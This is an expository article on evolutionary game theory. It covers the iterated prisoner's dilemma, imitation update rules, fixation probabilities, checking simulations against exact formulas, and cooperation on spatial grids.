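# Simulation in Evolutionary Game Theory: Structured Populations, Cycles in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ranking Policies by Imitation

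## Games, populations and imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies, or fixed ways of behaving, become more common when they earn high payoffs. A strategy's payoff depends on what everyone else is doing, so a strategy that thrives while rare may fail once it is common. Biologists usually interpret the payoff as reproductive success. Social scientists more often interpret the process as imitation, in which people copy someone who is doing better. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that neither interpretation requires the fully rational players of classical game theory.

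The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces evolutionary game theory to the biologist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 explained why males and females are about equally numerous even in species where most males never mate. When one sex is scarce, its members have more grandchildren on average, and the imbalance corrects itself. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the game-theoretic version into wide use with a 1973 paper on animal conflict. Researchers have since worked out a good part of the theory with equations. For much of the rest, they rely on agent-based simulation, in which a computer model represents each individual in a population and updates it by explicit rules.

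### The prisoner's dilemma, once and ten times

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn R each and two defectors earn P each. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors earn only 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. For repeated play, theorists add the condition (T + S)/2 < R, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The usual values meet this condition, since 2.5 < 3.

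Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

The donation game is a special case that will come up often. A cooperator loses c, the cost, to give the other player b, the benefit, with b greater than c. Mutual cooperation then earns each player b − c, a cooperator facing a defector gets −c, the defector gets b, and mutual defection earns 0. This game is convenient because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c whatever the other player does. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a cooperator gives up 2 against another cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The two games are still similar. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory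 using Agent-based Methods*, compare the standard payoffs with a donation game where b = 3 and c = 1. Adding 1 to each of its payoffs gives 4, 3, 1, 0, which differs from the standard game only in that the temptation to defect is 4 instead of 5.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet for many rounds, and a strategy becomes a rule that picks each move from the history so far. Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) ignore the history. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, a player using the strategy on the left earns these totals:

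| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 |

ALLC and TFT never defect first, so any pairing of the two yields ten rounds of cooperation. When ALLD meets TFT, ALLD scores 5 in the first round and TFT scores 0. Both then defect for the remaining nine rounds, earning 1 point each per round, so ALLD wins 14 to 9. TFT never outscores its opponent, and its overall performance depends on how many others in the population cooperate with it.

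Fixing the game at ten rounds keeps the arithmetic easy but gives players a reason to defect at the end. García and van Veelen (2018) give the standard argument in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*: nobody can retaliate after a known last round, so a rational player defects in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start. A rule that follows TFT for nine rounds and defects in the tenth would earn 32 against TFT, 2 more than TFT earns against itself. The example with three strategies works only because it leaves such rules out. Theorists usually avoid the problem by making the length uncertain. After each round the game continues with probability δ, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten when δ = 0.9.

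### Two classical tools

The table fixes what each pair earns, and the remaining question is which strategies spread. The older way to answer it is to ask which strategies could resist invasion once everybody used them. Write π(x|y) for the payoff of x against y. A strategy σ is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if for every other strategy μ one of these holds:

- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), or
- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ).

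A rare mutant meets residents almost all the time, so the first comparison is between its payoff against residents and the residents' payoff against each other. Meetings with other mutants matter only if those two payoffs are equal.

In the ten-round example, ALLD passes because it earns 10 against itself, while TFT earns 9 against it and ALLC earns 0. ALLC fails because a defector among cooperators earns 50 to their 30. TFT keeps out ALLD, which earns 14 against TFT while TFT earns 30 against itself. But TFT and ALLC each earn 30 whether they play TFT or ALLC, so TFT fails both conditions against ALLC by a tie. ALLC is a *neutral mutant*, a new strategy that earns the same as the residents, and only chance determines whether it spreads.

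Stability of this kind tells us where a population could stay and, as García and Traulsen (2025) remark in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, nothing about how it gets there. For that the standard tool is the *replicator equation*, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. If x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, π_i its average payoff and ⟨π⟩ the average over everyone, then

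dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − ⟨π⟩).

A strategy that earns more than average increases its share of the population, at a rate proportional to both its current share and how much more it earns. Suppose a population contains only TFT and ALLD, and x is the share playing TFT. A TFT player earns 30x + 9(1 − x) on average and an ALLD player earns 14x + 10(1 − x). These averages are equal at x = 1/17, or about 6%. TFT takes over when x starts above this value, and ALLD takes over when x starts below it.

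The equation makes strong assumptions. The population is infinite, so chance plays no part, and *well-mixed*, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A strategy with zero share stays at zero, so new strategies never appear.

### Finite populations

In a population of 100 with the same two strategies, a lone TFT player earns 9 from every opponent, while the defectors average slightly over 10. TFT earns less than defection until it has eight users. (The threshold is eight rather than six because players don't play against themselves, so users of a rare strategy meet each other less often.) Under the replicator equation, TFT would die out. In a finite population, it has some chance of reaching eight users by luck, after which selection favors it. Calculating that chance requires an *update rule*, which specifies who changes strategy at each step and whom they copy.

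Theorists borrowed the Moran process from population genetics. At each step, one individual is chosen for copying with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an individual picked uniformly at random. Fitness increases with payoff π and is commonly 1 − β + βπ or exp(βπ). The *selection intensity* β sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At β = 0, everyone has the same fitness and all change is due to chance. Traulsen and Hauert note that the exponential form allows any positive β, whereas the linear form fails if losses make fitness negative.

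The other common rule is imitation by pairwise comparison. One player looks at another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage of the other)).

This is the *Fermi rule*, named after a function from statistical physics. When payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is one half. As β grows, the rule approaches copying if and only if the other player earns more. At moderate β, players sometimes copy someone who earns less.

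The two rules use payoffs at different steps. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, stress that a player chosen for replacement in the Moran process cannot refuse the copied strategy. This suits biological reproduction better than it suits people deciding how to behave. The rules also have different large-population limits. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) compares four update rules and finds that only the Fermi rule does not yield the standard replicator equation, although under weak selection it takes the same form as a rule linear in payoffs.

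Without mutation, either process ends with everyone using one strategy. This is called *fixation*, and the *fixation probability* is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population. If all strategies earn the same, each of the N individuals' strategies is equally likely to take over, so a neutral mutant fixes with probability 1/N. Selection favours a mutant if its fixation probability is higher than this. A textbook chapter, *Moran Process*, gives the example of a reading group of four students in which one starts citing a preprint instead of the textbook. With the example's payoffs, the preprint takes over with probability 2/9 (about 22.2%), a little under the neutral 1/4. It took over in 21.1% of 2,000 simulated runs, which differs from 2/9 by about as much as chance alone would produce.

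With mutation, individuals occasionally switch to a random strategy, so no takeover is permanent and the population's long-run behavior does not depend on where it started. The natural quantity to measure is then the *stationary distribution*, the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

### One step of a simulation

Here is a complete simulation of the ten-round example under the Fermi rule, with mutation probability μ:

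```
give each of N players a strategy: ALLC, ALLD or TFT
repeat many times:
    for each player i:
        payoff[i] = average of i's ten-round totals
                    against all other players
    pick a player A at random
    with probability μ:
        A switches to a strategy drawn at random from the three
    otherwise:
        pick another player B at random
        with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-β × (payoff[B] - payoff[A]))):
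            A adopts B's strategy
    record how many players use each strategy
```

Suppose N = 100 and β = 0.1, with 50 players using TFT and 50 using ALLD. The TFT players average 19.4 points and the defectors 12.0. If A is a defector and B plays TFT, A switches with probability 0.68; if the roles are reversed, the probability is 0.32. After some hundreds of thousands of repetitions, the record approximates the stationary distribution. Nearly every step involves a choice, however, and some of these choices change the result.

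**Who meets whom.** In the program, everyone plays everyone. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018) call this complete matching in *An Introduction to ABED*, which describes a simulation package of that name. They warn that limited matching, where each player meets only a few others, can produce strikingly different behaviour. In the running example, suppose each player in a large population of TFT and ALLD meets one random opponent, and players copy anyone who earned more. A TFT player who met a defector scores 9 points, less than any defector, while one who met another TFT player scores 30, more than any defector. A TFT player therefore out-earns a defector only if it met another TFT player, so TFT spreads only if it already has the majority. The threshold has moved from 1/17 to 1/2, although the payoff table is the same. A Fermi rule with small β returns the threshold to near 1/17, because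 copying then depends on the size of each payoff gap and not just its sign. In a *structured population*, players meet only their neighbours on a grid or network, which is an even larger change from complete matching.

The program compares ten-round payoff totals, averaged over opponents, but it could equally have compared per-round averages. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that under the Fermi rule, adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. A reported β therefore means little without the payoff scale. Using β = 0.1 with totals gives the same model as β = 1 with per-round averages, but keeping β = 1 while switching from averages to totals raises the defector's chance of copying TFT from 68% to 99.9%.

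**Timing of revisions.** Here, one player revises at a time. In many programs, a fraction of the population revises in the same step, and the order of operations then matters. *Our first agent-based evolutionary model*, a chapter from a programming textbook, deliberately leads readers into the mistake of having all players collect payoffs and then revise one after another. The first player to revise changes strategy but keeps the payoff from the old one. A second player who sees that high payoff and copies the first player then adopts a strategy that did not earn it. The fix is for each player to store its new strategy and for all players to switch only once everyone has decided. The faulty version runs without errors and matches the verbal description of the model quite closely, so a reader of the published description could not tell which version produced the results.

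The Fermi rule is one of a family of imitation rules. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats the general case, in which the probability of imitation can be any non-decreasing function of the payoff difference. Players can also choose strategies without imitating, by comparing their payoff with an aspiration level or with what they would have earned by acting otherwise. Foster and colleagues show that the choice of rule matters when players differ, for example in how much they can contribute to a common pool. A strategy that earns a high payoff for one player may then be a poor choice for another who copies it. Rules based on copying limit the rate of cooperation in this case, and cooperation can exceed that limit under rules based on a player's own prospects.

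**Where mutants come from.** The program draws mutants evenly from three strategies, two of which, ALLC and TFT, cooperate with cooperators. García and Traulsen consider this set biased because those two would together make up two thirds of the population even without selection. When they added the missing strategies that also condition on the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. When strategies consist of numbers, such as a probability of cooperating, the programmer must also decide how far a mutation can move them and whether one mutation can change several at once. Adami and colleagues ran one game under two such encodings and got different evolutionary paths to the same end points.

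### Why people simulate

Simulation is unnecessary when exact formulas are available, as they sometimes are. For two strategies in a well-mixed finite population, there is an exact expression for the fixation probability. With more strategies, exact results are still possible in the *small-mutation limit*, where mutants are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. Adami and colleagues agree that finite size alone is no reason to abandon mathematics, but they argue for simulation because the other conditions rarely hold. They estimate that the small-mutation limit requires a mutation rate below roughly 1/N², or one in ten thousand for a population of 100. Even bacteria, with their low mutation rates, live in populations so large that many beneficial mutants compete at the same time.

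Exact calculation is also difficult because the number of possible states grows quickly. A hundred players with three strategies can be in 5,151 states if only the number using each strategy matters, and a computer can handle that exactly. With ten strategies there are about four trillion. If the players sit on a grid, so that it matters who uses which strategy, even three strategies give 3^100 states, a number with 48 digits. The number of strategies for a repeated game also grows very rapidly with memory. García and van Veelen count 2^70 rules that depend on the last three rounds. A simulation doesn't have to list all these states, because it visits only the ones that the population passes through.

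Simulation allows this freedom, but its results are weaker than a theorem. Izquierdo and colleagues concede that each run concerns one choice of parameter values, and that seeing an outcome many times does not show that it must always occur. They defend simulation for more limited uses. One is to check whether a theorem that holds for infinite populations or vanishing mutation is still roughly right for 100 players and a mutation rate of 1%. Another is to explore cases that no theorem covers and look for patterns that someone might later prove.

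Computer scientists also use imitation models to rank trained policies (programs that have learned how to act in some game), a purpose largely separate from explaining nature or society. They measure how each policy performs against the others and record the results in a payoff table like the one for ALLC, ALLD and TFT. They then model a population whose members imitate one another's policies based on these payoffs, and rank each policy by the share of time the population spends using it.

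## Exact calculations for well-mixed populations, and simulations checked against them

When a well-mixed population contains only two strategies, a short sum gives the exact chance that a single mutant takes over. Researchers can use this result to check a simulation, since a program that gets it wrong is unreliable for cases where the exact answer is unknown.

### The chance that one mutant takes over

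Suppose j of the N players use strategy A, the others use B, and nobody mutates. Under both the Moran process and the Fermi rule, one step changes j by at most one. Write T⁺_j for the probability that j rises, T⁻_j for the probability that it falls, and φ_j for the chance that A eventually takes over. Clearly φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. In between, the chance of takeover now must equal the average chance one step later:

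φ_j = T⁻_j φ_{j−1} + (1 − T⁻_j − T⁺_j) φ_j + T⁺_j φ_{j+1}.

Rearranging gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1}), where γ_j = T⁻_j / T⁺_j.

So the gain in A's chances from having one more player is γ_j times the previous gain. The first gain is φ_1 itself, the second is γ_1φ_1, the third is γ_1γ_2φ_1, and so on. All N gains together must add up to 1, and therefore

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}).

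Traulsen and Hauert give this derivation in their review. The result depends only on the ratio of down-steps to up-steps, so steps in which nothing changes don't affect it. If payoffs play no role, every γ_j is 1 and the formula gives the neutral value 1/N.

Under the Fermi rule, the ratio is γ_j = exp(−β(π_A − π_B)). The Moran process with fitness exp(βπ) has the same ratio, so the two rules give every mutant the same fixation probability, although they take different numbers of steps to reach fixation.

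If A's payoff advantage is a constant d, the sum is a geometric series:

φ_1 = (1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−Nβd)).

The donation game is a case of this kind. On average a cooperator earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector, however many cooperators there are. (The second term arises because cooperators cannot receive their own benefit.) For a population of 50 the formula gives:

| βd | fixation probability | runs needed for a 10% standard error |
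|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | about 940 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 4,900 |
| −0.1 | 0.0007 | about 140,000 |

A mutant with the advantage in the first row is almost five times as likely as a neutral one to take over the population, but it still fails nine times out of ten, usually because its few copies die out by chance early on.

The last column gives the number of independent simulation runs needed to estimate the takeover probability p with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of a tenth of p. The share of takeovers in n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so the number needed is n = 100(1 − p)/p. When takeovers are rare, this means running the program until it has produced about a hundred of them. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of p requires nearly four times as many runs, or about 540,000 in the last row.

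Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived the closed form for the Fermi rule and found that it agreed very well with simulations of 20 players, using 10,000 runs for each plotted point. Such a comparison can only cover events common enough to appear in 10,000 runs. In their prisoner's dilemma, which uses payoff totals, a cooperator always earns 21 points less than a defector. At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0036, or about 36 times in 10,000 runs. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too low for the event to be observed by brute-force simulation.

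### Tit-for-tat against defectors, and the one-third law

In the ten-round example the advantage is not constant. With i players using TFT and the rest using ALLD, TFT's average payoff minus ALLD's is

(17i − N − 20) / (N − 1).

TFT is therefore ahead once i exceeds (N + 20)/17. In a population of 50 that is 4.1, so five players are enough.

Putting these differences into the general formula for N = 50 gives a single TFT player a fixation probability of 7.6% at β = 0.1, nearly four times the neutral 2%. The probability falls to 2.4% at β = 1 and 0.35% at β = 2. Stronger selection makes TFT less likely to reach five players, with the chance falling from about 17% at β = 0.1 to 3.5% at β = 1. From five players onward, stronger selection helps TFT, but its chance of taking over only rises from about 44% to 70%, which is too little to offset the lower chance of reaching five. In the other direction,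 a single defector takes over a TFT population with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ at β = 0.1.

Selection can favor a mutant that starts at a disadvantage. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, found a condition for this when each of two strategies is the best response to itself, so that a mutant earns more than the residents only above some threshold frequency. Under their *one-third law*, if selection is weak and the population is large, selection favors the mutant's takeover when that threshold is below one third.

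The third comes from the formula for φ_1. Write Δ_i for the mutant's payoff advantage when it has i copies. For small β,

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × [(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_{N−1}].

The advantage at i copies thus has weight N − i. Low numbers count for more because a lineage that begins with one copy must pass through them and often dies out before reaching higher ones. Since Δ_i changes linearly with i, the sum has the same sign as Δ at the weighted average of i, which is (N + 1)/3. In a large population this is a frequency of one third. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) accordingly states the law as the condition that the mutant is fitter than average when it makes up a third of the population.

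In the running example the threshold is 1/17, far below one third, so TFT easily meets the condition. The exact condition for finite N is 14N > 43, so four players are enough. Nowak and colleagues calculate that with three players the game would have to last more than 10.5 rounds. In a large population, it only has to last more than three.

ALLD, which passed the classical stability test, can therefore fail a test designed for finite populations. Nowak and colleagues propose that a strategy in a finite population should count as stable only if a single mutant both earns less than the residents and has a lower chance of taking over than a neutral mutant. Against TFT, ALLD meets the first requirement at every population size, but with four or more players it fails the second when selection is weak.

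The law holds only when selection is weak relative to population size, and a fixed β stops being weak as N grows. At β = 0.1, TFT's fixation probability is 3.8 times the neutral value for N = 50 and about 4.4 times for N = 100, but only 0.8 times for N = 1,000, where the lone mutant has to reach about 60 copies before selection favors it. Relative to the neutral value, TFT's chance of fixation is therefore highest in populations of intermediate size. Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern in the Moran process.

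### When mutations are rare

A fixation probability concerns a single mutant, but the strategies a population uses in the long run depend on a steady supply of mutants. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) shows how to find these strategies in the small-mutation limit, where mutants appear one at a time. Everyone then uses the same strategy almost all the time, so it is enough to track which strategy the population is using rather than every possible mixture.

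With K strategies this leaves a Markov chain on K uniform states. (A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one.) The probability of moving from "all i" to "all j" is the probability that a j-mutant appears among i-players, multiplied by its fixation probability. The stationary distribution is the set of long-run shares that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. For two strategies with equal mutation rates, the population spends a share

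φ_A / (φ_A + φ_B)

of its time at "all A". In the constant-advantage example with N = 50 and βd = 0.1, this is 0.0958/(0.0958 + 0.0007), or about 99.3%. An advantage that usually fails to carry one mutant to takeover still dominates over the long run, because mutants keep coming and the reverse takeover is so much rarer.

Fudenberg and Imhof analyze a game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself, under the Moran process. In a population of 10, the strategies' long-run shares are 71.6%, 6.1% and 22.3%. In a population of 50, the third strategy's share is 91.8%. They then make players of the second strategy a hundred times less likely to mutate than the others. In the population of 10, that strategy's share rises from 6.1% to 86.7% with the payoffs unchanged, because fewer mutants arise to displace it and each period in which the population plays it lasts a hundred times longer.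 Programmers often set all mutation rates equal for convenience, but this assumption can greatly change the long-run shares.

If the running example had only TFT and ALLD, the population would spend almost all its time at TFT. Adding ALLC lets defectors return indirectly, which produces a cycle. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) proves that the method also extends to games whose players have different roles, with a separate population for each role. α-Rank, a method for ranking trained policies, relies on this kind of calculation.

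Fudenberg and Imhof (2007), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, let the mutation rate go to zero and then let the population size go to infinity. Taking the limits in the opposite order can give a different answer, because a large population with a small but fixed mutation rate may never be uniform.

### How rare is rare enough?

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, measured the gap between the true stationary distribution of a two-strategy game and the rare-mutation approximation. They proved that for most games with N players, a mutation rate of the order of 1/(N ln N) or smaller keeps the error small. But in a coexistence game, where each strategy does better when the other is common, the rate must be below the order of e^(−N)/√N, which is about 3 × 10⁻²³ for 50 players.

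In a coexistence game, selection pulls the population back toward a mixture of the two strategies, so the time until one disappears grows exponentially with N. The formula for φ_1 still gives the right fixation probability, but fixation may take extremely long. New mutants then arrive while both strategies are still present, and fixation probabilities calculated for a lone mutant in a uniform population no longer apply.

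Even for other games, 1/(N ln N) describes how the threshold scales with N and is a bad value to use directly in a program. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) treats any mutation rate below this value, about 0.0022 for N = 100, as small enough. But in an exact solution of Wu and colleagues' model with 100 players and no payoff differences, the population is mixed about 86% of the time at that rate, about 10% at 1/N² (0.0001), and 1% at a rate near 0.00001. This fits the more cautious 1/N² rule of thumb from Adami and colleagues.

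Some exact results still hold when mutations are more common than that. With two strategies, the population moves up from j − 1 to j as often as it moves back down in the long run, so the stationary distribution ψ satisfies ψ_j = ψ_{j−1} × T⁺_{j−1}/T⁻_j. A program can use this to compute the whole distribution one state at a time, at any mutation rate and any β. With more strategies, *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) gives conditions for a strategy to be more common than average at any mutation rate, provided selection is weak. One condition applies at low rates and another at high rates, so a strategy that does well when mutants are rare may do badly when they are frequent. Simulation is usually the practical choice when there are many strategies, selection is strong and mutation is frequent.

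### Exact methods and simulation compared

*Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares three methods of finding fixation probabilities, fixation times and stationary distributions for the Moran process with two strategies. The first evaluates the formulas directly. The second writes all the transition probabilities into a matrix and solves a system of linear equations. The third is simulation.

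The running time of the two exact methods grew in proportion to N and did not depend on the game or on β. A program that recalculates every product γ_1γ_2⋯γ_k from scratch takes time proportional to N², and an equally naive program for the average duration of successful takeovers takes time proportional to N³. Storing the running product avoids this repeated work. Strong selection can also make the products too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, which is one reason to add logarithms instead. In one of their examples, with only 20 players and β = 100, a single γ_j is about 10⁸⁴, and multiplying four of these exceeds the limit.

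The direct formulas apply only when the population's state moves one step at a time along a line. The matrix method applies more widely, but its matrix becomes enormous if the players occupy positions on a network.

Simulation can handle almost any model, and the computing time depends on the game. The total time is the number of runs multiplied by the length of each run, and one can be small while the other is large. If a mutant takes over in half the runs, few runs are needed for a good relative estimate of that probability, but each run may be extremely long if the game favors coexistence. Hindersin and colleagues save time by skipping steps in which nothing happens. With one mutant among 50 players and no selection, fewer than 4% of Moran steps change the population. Their program draws the length of each idle stretch at random from the correct distribution and jumps to the next change.

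They then checked the simulations against the exact answers in three small games: one with a dominant strategy, one with coexistence, and a coordination game in which each strategy does best against itself. Most of the simulated stationary distributions were close to the exact ones, but the simulation clearly failed for the coordination game under strong selection. The population settled into nearly everyone playing one strategy and hardly ever switched to the other, so a single run gave a badly distorted estimate of the long-run shares.

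Hindersin and colleagues suggest starting several runs in different places and averaging them. That helps in their game, where the two strategies are symmetric. But if the strategies differ and no run crosses from one side to the other, the average mostly reflects how many runs were started on each side. The rare-mutation chain works better in that case, because it gives the frequency of crossings from fixation probabilities, without any crossing having to occur in a simulation.

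### Checking a program and choosing the number of runs

ABED, the simulation package by Izquierdo and colleagues, covers many of the update rules that theorists have analyzed, so users can run models whose answers are already known. They can also change most parameters while a simulation is running, but ABED has no grids or networks. *Analysis of these models*, a chapter in a programming textbook, shows how to compare simulations with exact calculations for a game in which two players earn 1 each by coordinating on one strategy, 2 each by coordinating on the other, and nothing otherwise. One hundred players start out evenly split between the strategies, and players copy those who earned more. Multiplying out the transition matrix gives a 6.66% chance that everyone uses the better strategy after 500 revisions. The chapter asks readers to estimate this figure by simulation. With 1,000 runs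 the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so a correct program should usually give an estimate between 5% and 8.3%, and a result of 10% would point to a mistake.

In the textbook's program, several players can revise their strategies at once, while in the exact calculation they revise one at a time. According to the chapter, this should make little difference as long as few players revise together. The mismatch could still cause a small discrepancy between the simulated and exact results, which more runs would not remove.

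The same kind of check works for the models above. With β = 0, a single mutant should take over in 1/N of the runs. In a donation game, the fraction should match the closed form for constant d, and for TFT against ALLD it should match the full sum. The last check can catch errors that the first two miss, such as a payoff table with two entries swapped.

The number of runs needed depends on what is being estimated. For a fixation probability, Hindersin and colleagues start with 100 runs and continue until the number of runs exceeds x(1 − x)/(δε²), where x is the current estimate, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For x = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 1,600 runs. Because ε is an absolute error, the rule is unsafe for rare events. The mutant with fixation probability 0.0007 has a 93% chance of never taking over in the first 100 runs. In that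 case x is zero, so the required number of runs is also zero, and the program stops with an estimate of zero. It is safer to fix a relative error, or to continue until a set number of takeovers has occurred. If there are none in n runs, the result to report is the 95% upper limit, which is roughly 3/n.

Estimating long-run shares requires a different rule. One run is enough in principle, because with mutation the share of time spent in each state converges to the stationary distribution from any starting point. But the run has to be long enough to contain many moves between the states where the population lingers. Hindersin and colleagues stop when the recorded distribution barely changes from one stretch of the run to the next, but a run can easily meet that criterion while the population is stuck at one end.

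An example in the textbook chapter shows how long a population can take to reach its stationary distribution. Thirty players play the coexistence game Hawk-Dove, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's move. A revising player picks a strategy at random with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Starting with 28 hawks, the population reaches an even split after about 390 revisions and stays near it until about ten million revisions have passed. The stationary distribution puts most of its weight on an all-hawk population, but it describes the population well only after about ten billion revisions. With 50 players and the same error rate, the stationary distribution is completely different. A simulation stopped at a million revisions would show just a stable mixture, which may well be the more relevant answer for any real population.

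Successive steps of one run are also strongly correlated, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the size of the error. In another Hawk-Dove simulation, the chapter compares the fluctuations around the even split with a theoretical standard deviation of 1/(2√N). The simulated and theoretical values are close for 20 players (0.108 and 0.112) and for 2,000 players (0.0117 and 0.0112), but for 200 players the simulated value is about a quarter higher (0.044 and 0.035). Each simulated value comes from 10,000 ticks of the program's clock, in which each player revises only about a hundred times. The gap may be chance, but without a reported error a reader can't tell. Several independent runs from different starting points would settle this, because the standard error could be calculated from the differences between runs.

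## Simulations on grids and networks

In a well-mixed population, cooperators meet defectors as often as everyone else does. If players interact only with their neighbours, adjacent cooperators get most of the benefits of cooperation, which may be enough for them to survive without memory, reputation or punishment. Most of what we know about such populations comes from simulation, and the results depend heavily on details that look unimportant.

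### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid with one player in each cell. The players have no memory and play a single round at a time. Each generation has three steps:

1. Every player plays once with each of its eight neighbours (the cells a chess king could reach) and once with itself, and adds up the nine payoffs.
2. Every player compares the nine totals in its 3×3 block, including its own, and picks the strategy of the player with the highest total.
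3. All players switch to the strategies they have picked at the same moment.

Mutual cooperation gives R = 1, and S and P are both 0, so the temptation payoff T is the only parameter. Only the starting arrangement is random. Cooperators would die out in a well-mixed population, but *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) reports that on the grid the two strategies coexist forever for many values of T, in patterns that either freeze or keep moving. When T is between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settles near 0.318 from most starting arrangements.

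This range follows from the payoffs. A cooperator earns at most 9, when all its neighbours cooperate. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5T. This is more than 9 when T > 1.8, so defectors then gain ground at corners. On a straight border, a defector touches only three cooperators and earns 3T, while the cooperator facing it earns 6 (from five neighbours and itself). Cooperators therefore gain ground along straight borders when T < 2. When T is between 1.8 and 2, both happen at once and neither strategy takes over.

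In the ten-round example, TFT needs a share of about 6% to beat ALLD in a large well-mixed population. On a grid with eight neighbours, no self-play and the copy-the-best rule, two adjacent TFT players are enough. Each earns 30 from its partner and 9 from each of seven defectors, for a total of 93. The best-placed defectors touch both TFT players and earn 2 × 14 + 6 × 10 = 88. Every defector around the pair switches to TFT, and the block then grows until it fills the grid. A lone TFT player earns 72 to its neighbours' 84 and disappears. If players also play themselves, even a lone TFT player wins, 102 to 94.

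This calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund report simulations by Lindgren and Nordahl in which one move in a hundred went wrong and players could respond to the opponent's previous move. TFT took over the grid in less than a thousandth of the payoff combinations, because one mistake sends two TFT players into a long run of alternating defections.

Single-round cooperation is also much harder to sustain with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With self-play, a cooperator on a straight border earns 18 and the defector facing it earns 21, so cooperators cannot advance. Nowak and May's payoffs favor cooperators more, partly because P = S. A cooperator among defectors therefore loses nothing by cooperating, which puts the game on the boundary of the prisoner's dilemma.

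### Updating one player at a time

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, questioned the assumption that all players update at the same time. They argued that natural populations seldom have a global clock, so a simulation of such a population should update at most one player at a time. On a 99×99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the middle, simultaneous updating reproduced the symmetrical, ever-changing pattern that Nowak and May had found. When Huberman and Glance updated players one at a time, with the same payoffs and copy-the-best rule, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

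Updating players one at a time may hurt cooperators because it stops them from advancing along straight borders, which is their only way of gaining ground. Suppose T = 1.85 and one defector on a straight border switches to cooperation before its neighbours do. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and earn 4T = 7.4, while the best cooperators it can see earn 7, so it normally switches back at its next turn. Simultaneous updating avoids this because the whole border moves forward together and stays straight. Defectors can still advance at corners when players update one at a time, since 5T = 9.25 is more than 9.

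Huberman and Glance also tried updating players one at a time using out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. Cooperators can therefore survive without perfect synchrony, although Huberman and Glance used the result to argue that delays do not simply bring back the synchronous patterns.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations over a wider range of payoffs and rules. They replaced the copy-the-best rule with one in which a player with total score A has a weight of A^m in the competition for a cell. If m = 0, only chance matters. If m = 1, the probability of taking the cell is proportional to the score, and as m grows the rule approaches copy-the-best. In their account of the results, Nowak and Sigmund concede Huberman and Glance's finding that coexistence requires simultaneous updating under copy-the-best at high T. But cooperators survive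 under either kind of timing over substantial other ranges. With m = 1, they even survive at more values of T when players update one at a time, although the range is small in both cases.

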